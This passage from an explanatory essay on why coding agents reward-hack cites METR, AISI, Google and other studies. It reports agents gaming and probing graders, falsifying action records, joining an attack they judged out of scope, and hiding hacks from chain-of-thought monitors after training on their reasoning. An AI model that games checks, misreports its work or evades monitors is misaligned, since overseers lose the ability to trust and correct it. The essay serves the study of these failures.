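The agents formed hypotheses about where their score came from and tested them, roughly as Cohen expects advanced agents to do. A few ran something like his paper test by leaving behind scripts that would report on the grader when it checked their work. These scripts could help only other agents, because the agents that wrote them would have stopped running by then, and the scripts might have spoiled those agents' own results. Some had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the grader would disqualify them for it.

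METR found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

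At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In every case METR saw, the purpose was to fool the automatic grader, not a person. Oddly, the agents showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a grader with the full record could also have read.

METR couldn't question the main model involved, and it relied on other AI models to read most of the material. One commenter on the investigation blamed ExploitGym itself, since METR estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and an agent given one of those can only fail or cheat.

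### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from what agents write while they work. OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a model's written reasoning often explicitly states a plan to subvert the task. But rewards can change what a model writes as well as how it acts.

Google measured the effects in an existing small training run, separate from any product, that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words to do with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

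If hacks also became 26 percent more common, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Training against a model's stated reasoning can therefore reduce how often it mentions hacking without reducing how often it hacks. METR had warned in 2025 that penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

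Golechha and colleagues also found silent hacking when they strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Reasoning that looks honest is therefore weak evidence that an agent wasn't pursuing the score.

### Score, habit or misunderstanding

Coding agents may cheat for at least three reasons. They may pursue the score, working out what the grader will accept and supplying it regardless of what the user asked for. They may repeat habits that scored well in training, such as looking for stored answers, without aiming at a score. Or they may be unsure what the user asked for and think that a shortcut is allowed.

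Misunderstanding probably explains some of AISI's cases, but it doesn't explain o3's ten answers of "no" or the agents that knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope. Instructions not to cheat should also have helped a confused agent, but they barely affected o3.

There is a better case that the models cheat out of habit. On one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained on examples of minor cheating, without reward. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues could raise or lower a model's rate of cheating by training it on documents that only discussed the subject. These results fit Turner's view that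 reward strengthens whatever led to it without becoming the model's goal.

Habit alone doesn't explain the ExploitGym agents well, though. They had the correct flag but held it back because of a belief about the grader, and they kept changing their plans as they learned more. Hacker-Opus is also hard to explain as a set of fixed tricks, since its behavior depended on whether there was a grader to satisfy. Still, the ExploitGym agents that risked their own results for the others weren't pursuing only their own scores.

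Whether a model memorizes particular loopholes or learns to seek reward in general may depend on how many loopholes its training contains. Golechha and colleagues suggest that memorizing is simpler when there are only three, but that general reward-seeking becomes simpler when there is a great variety. Their own patchy results and the behavior of Hacker-Opus, which was trained on 80 environments, fit this idea. But the two experiments used different models and differed in many other ways. A better test would train copies of one model on 3, 30 and 300 loopholes, then give each copy a grader with a loophole it had never seen.

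Researchers can also change the request and the grader separately. Suppose an agent has stored the three leap-year answers and believes what it is told.

| What changes | If it pursues the score | If it repeats a habit | If it was unsure what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds that the function must work for every year | Stores the answers | Stores the answers | Writes the rule |
| The agent learns that the grader will also try secret years | Writes the rule | Stores the answers | Probably writes the rule |
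| The agent learns that nobody will grade the function | Has no reason to store the answers | Stores the answers | May store the answers |

METR's added instructions to o3 were a version of the first change, which can't distinguish pursuit of the score from habit. ExploitGym came close to the second by accident, because the agents believed there was an extra check and acted accordingly. The tests in which Hacker-Opus had no clear grader resemble the third. The ExploitGym and Hacker-Opus results both suggest that the agents were pursuing the score, at least in those models.

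It is difficult to get an agent to believe what it is told. When Golechha and colleagues told a model that often misbehaved that it was being evaluated, its misbehavior fell more than when they told it to act ethically, although the effect was small and they tested only two models. An agent that suspects a test may act as if someone is grading it, regardless of the prompt.

An unsolvable task avoids part of this problem, because an agent can pass it only by cheating and should instead report failure. Anthropic added an unsolvable task to its checks on new models in 2026, after its earlier checks had missed serious misbehavior.

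Overall rates of cheating are less informative about the cause. They depend heavily on the tasks, since o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on one of METR's sets as on the other. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training matter more. A low rate could mean that an agent does what users ask, or that it pursues the score and has learned that graders of that kind catch cheats. It is hard to tell which. Even Hacker-Opus's makers, who knew exactly what they had trained it to do, found it very hard to see from ordinary behavioral tests that anything was wrong.
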